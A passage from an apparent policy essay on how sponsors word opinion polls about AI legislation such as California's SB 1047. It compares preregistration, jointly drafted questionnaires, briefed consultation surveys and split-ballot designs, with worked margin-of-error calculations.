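TechNet asked voters twice whether they preferred a single national AI policy, and announced the second result, which was 4 points higher. A preregistered plan would have made TechNet choose in advance which result to announce. The plan wouldn't have changed the alternative TechNet offered, 50 separate state policies, which had far more influence on the result.

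Preregistration would mainly have made the California Chamber of Commerce's question about SB 1047 public earlier, before interviews began on August 9, 2024, and more than two weeks before the percentages reached the press. Reporters and the bill's author would have had time to object to the phrases "state bureaucrats" and "small startup companies." The filing date would also have made it obvious that the question described the bill as it stood before the August 15 amendments.

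Even with preregistration, the Chamber could have asked the same question and reported the same 28% support. A reporter might also have taken the preregistration as a sign of quality. A sponsor can test several wordings in private, choose the most favorable and then preregister that one. Preregistration therefore needs to be paired with a check on the question itself.

### Writing the questionnaire with an opponent

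In joint drafting, the sponsor and an opponent first agree on a factual description of the proposal. Each side then writes its own arguments and checks the other's for false claims. Both should receive the complete results, so neither can withhold unfavorable ones.

Writing a questionnaire jointly with an opponent prevents invented provisions and weak versions of the other side's case. It doesn't improve the sample, and it can miss objections that neither author cares about. The poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, for example, left the size of the fines out of its main question on SB 1047. The main drawback is the time it takes, and the sponsor also has to find an opponent willing to take part.

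Common Sense Media used a weaker form of the same idea when it hired a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together. Each firm can catch wording that favors the other party, but disputes over AI rules often cross party lines. Because both firms work for the same client, neither has much reason to make sure the questions are fair to AI companies. A better pairing would have been TechNet and the Tech Oversight Project, which disagree about preemption and had already hired the same polling firm.

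### The Maryland consultation surveys

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has developed joint drafting furthest. Its surveys brief people on a proposal and show them arguments from both sides before asking for their opinion. The program's *What is Public Consultation?* says the program tries to develop this material with policymakers, and invites them and advocates on different sides to propose material and give final approval. The summary of its 2025 AI survey, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, says only that experts from each side "reviewed" the content, and doesn't name them.

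The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, took about 20 minutes. The program surveyed 1,202 adults online between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Respondents first read about AI's benefits, including an estimate that it would add several trillion dollars to the world economy, and about harms such as biased decisions and stolen data.

The first proposal would require new AI programs to pass a test before being used for decisions that greatly affect people, such as loan approvals. Respondents read five arguments for it and five against, in alternating order, and rated how convincing each was. They then scored the proposal from 0 to 10 before choosing "favor" or "oppose."

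Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for the opposing ones. The most successful opposing argument was that the tests would give federal bureaucrats too much power over AI programs. In the end, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it.

In the first pair, 83% of respondents found the argument for testing convincing and 60% the argument against, so at least 43% found both convincing. The 0-to-10 scores also suggest that support was weaker than the final result implies. Only 70% scored the proposal above 5, the point labeled "just tolerable," so at least 9 percentage points of the final 79% support came from people who found it no better than tolerable. The final question had no "not sure" option.

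The briefing also wasn't entirely neutral. Its description of the proposal compared the tests to those the government requires for new drugs, which is one of the supporters' arguments. Opponents had to use part of their first argument to deny the comparison. Even so, respondents saw a much fuller case against the proposal than in almost any advocate's poll.

### Is a briefed public the real public?

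A consultation survey estimates what the public would think after a balanced briefing, but most voters will never spend 20 minutes weighing arguments about AI testing. A legislator may therefore be more interested in what voters think now.

The program's later work allows a rough test. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026) lists short questions on similar proposals, with no arguments for or against, for 2026 surveys in competitive states and districts. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from Voice of the People, a nonprofit that works with the program, reports the results alongside those of a national survey of 2,509 adults in February.

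| Proposal | 2025, after briefing and arguments | 2026, national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests for new AI programs that make high-impact decisions | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such programs already in use | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 80% | 86% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 79% |

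If the national survey used the same short wording as the state and district ones, the briefing made little difference. The biggest gaps were 5 and 6 points, with briefed respondents less supportive in both cases. Lower support makes sense for the treaty, because the 2025 version would have let a United Nations agency inspect American weapons, while the short version didn't mention inspections.

This weakens the objection for these five proposals, but the comparison isn't an experiment. The surveys were six months apart, and the short question on testing, at least, was one-sided. Both surveys also made people choose between "favor" and "oppose." When "not sure" isn't an option, perhaps about four in five people will favor almost any safety measure that sounds reasonable.

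Another problem is that the program chose its 2026 topics from policies on which, according to Voice of the People, earlier surveys had consistently found majorities in both parties. Its finding of broad agreement partly reflects that choice, and it can't show how often Republicans and Democrats agree about AI in general.

The objection also assumes that an ordinary poll measures what the public already thinks. When few people have heard of a bill, the sponsor's one-sentence description is also a briefing, but shorter and less balanced. A consultation survey is better for judging whether a policy is acceptable to people who understand it, but it is a poor guide to an election, where advertising is seldom balanced and most people won't study the issue. Participedia's *Public Consultation Survey* (2023) also notes that participants don't interact, so they can't test their views on each other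 as legislators do.

### Giving each side half the sample

In a split ballot, each side writes its own question about the same bill, so the two sides don't have to agree on wording. Both questions use the same answer options, including "not sure." Early in the survey, the computer randomly assigns each respondent one of the two questions. The sponsor publishes both results and treats the gap between them as a measure of how much the answer depends on the wording.

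AIPI and the Chamber each interviewed about 1,000 Californians in early August 2024. Suppose they had pooled their money, and one firm had asked 1,000 voters AIPI's question and another 1,000 the Chamber's. Suppose support was 60% with AIPI's wording and 35% with the Chamber's. The gap is 25 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

The margin of error on the gap is 1.96 times that, or about ±4 points, and would be about ±6 if weighting widened it by a third. So the wording would clearly have had a large effect on support. It would account for roughly 25 of the 37 points that separated the two real polls, leaving about 12 for other causes, such as the different samples and the Chamber's earlier question about jobs.

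An honest headline would be that between 35% and 60% of voters support the bill, depending on how the pollster describes it. That range is far wider than the ±2.2 points normally reported for a poll of 2,000, and it isn't a confidence interval. Support under a fair wording would probably fall between the results for the two hostile wordings, but it might not, since both could lean the same way. The sponsor also shouldn't average the two results and announce 47.5%, because that assumes the slants are equal and opposite.

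A split ballot leaves the bias in place but shows how large it might be, and it stops the sponsor from quoting only its own version. It takes almost no extra work beyond some drafting, though it reduces precision, giving each result a margin of ±3.1 points. Adding versions gets expensive, however. Kaufman warns that detecting differences among as few as five wordings can take several thousand respondents. With 2,000 people and five versions, each version would get 400, and the margin on the difference between any two would be about ±7 points.

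Academic researchers have used split ballots for decades. TechNet apparently included one in its November 2025 poll, but it wrote both versions of the question. No sponsor of an AI poll appears to have given half its sample the other side's question. If an opponent refuses to take part, the sponsor can take the wording from the opponent's published letters or press releases. The same design could also settle the argument about briefings, by giving a full briefing to a random half of the sample and a short question to the rest.

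### Why sponsors hold back

Sponsors have some good reasons to avoid these methods, the first being that they take time. TechNet polled while Congress was deciding whether to put preemption in the defense bill, and weeks of negotiation over wording could have made the result useless. The poll that AIPI wrote with Ball came after the California Legislature had passed SB 1047, so it could influence only the governor.

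Another is secrecy, because a questionnaire often contains the arguments that a campaign plans to use, and filing it publicly would show them to the other side. A registry could solve most of this by sealing each filing until the sponsor releases a result or, say, six months pass. Sponsors could leave private message tests unregistered, as Brazil allows for polls that aren't meant for the public. But a sponsor that later wanted to publish such a test would have to disclose that it hadn't preregistered it.

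Preregistration and split ballots cost less than sponsors might think. Joint drafting takes more staff time, and a 20-minute survey costs more than adding a few questions to someone else's.

The biggest obstacle is that groups gain little from being candid. A poll showing 35% to 60% support makes a duller story than a rival's poll showing 75%, and few newsrooms treat the poll with the range as better. If only one side uses a split ballot, the other side can quote the less favorable half against it. A group might earn a reputation for honesty over several years, but the bill it cares about may come to a vote within a month.

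### What users of polls could require

The people who use polls are therefore better placed to change this than the sponsors are. A newsroom offered an exclusive could ask whether the sponsor filed the questionnaire before the interviews and whether the sponsor has run other polls on the same bill. For an unfamiliar bill, the newsroom could also ask for a split ballot that includes the opponents' wording.

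Newsrooms could borrow the idea behind registered reports. An editor would read the questionnaire, ask for changes, and agree to cover the poll before anyone had seen the results. The sponsor would be guaranteed coverage, but would have to ask fair questions and risk an embarrassing result. Editors may dislike giving up the option to drop a boring story, but they could promise a short item instead of a full article. I think this is the most promising change because it gives sponsors a reason to be candid.

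Websites that average election polls already exclude firms that won't disclose basic information. Databases of AI polls could take the milder step of labeling each result as preregistered, jointly written, split or none of these. Journalists and legislative staff could then filter by label.

Legislative committees could require any witness who cites a poll to submit the whole questionnaire and a list of the sponsor's other polls on the bill. This requirement wouldn't cover private meetings, where lobbyists probably use polls most. A general law with fines like Brazil's would probably face a First Amendment challenge in the United States, and Brazil's rules cover only elections.

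A committee could also commission the poll itself. It would ask the leading supporter and opponent of a bill to write one question each, hire a firm to put each question to a different random half of 2,000 voters, and publish everything before the hearing. The two sides would not have to trust each other, and each would know in advance that its rival's wording would appear beside its own.
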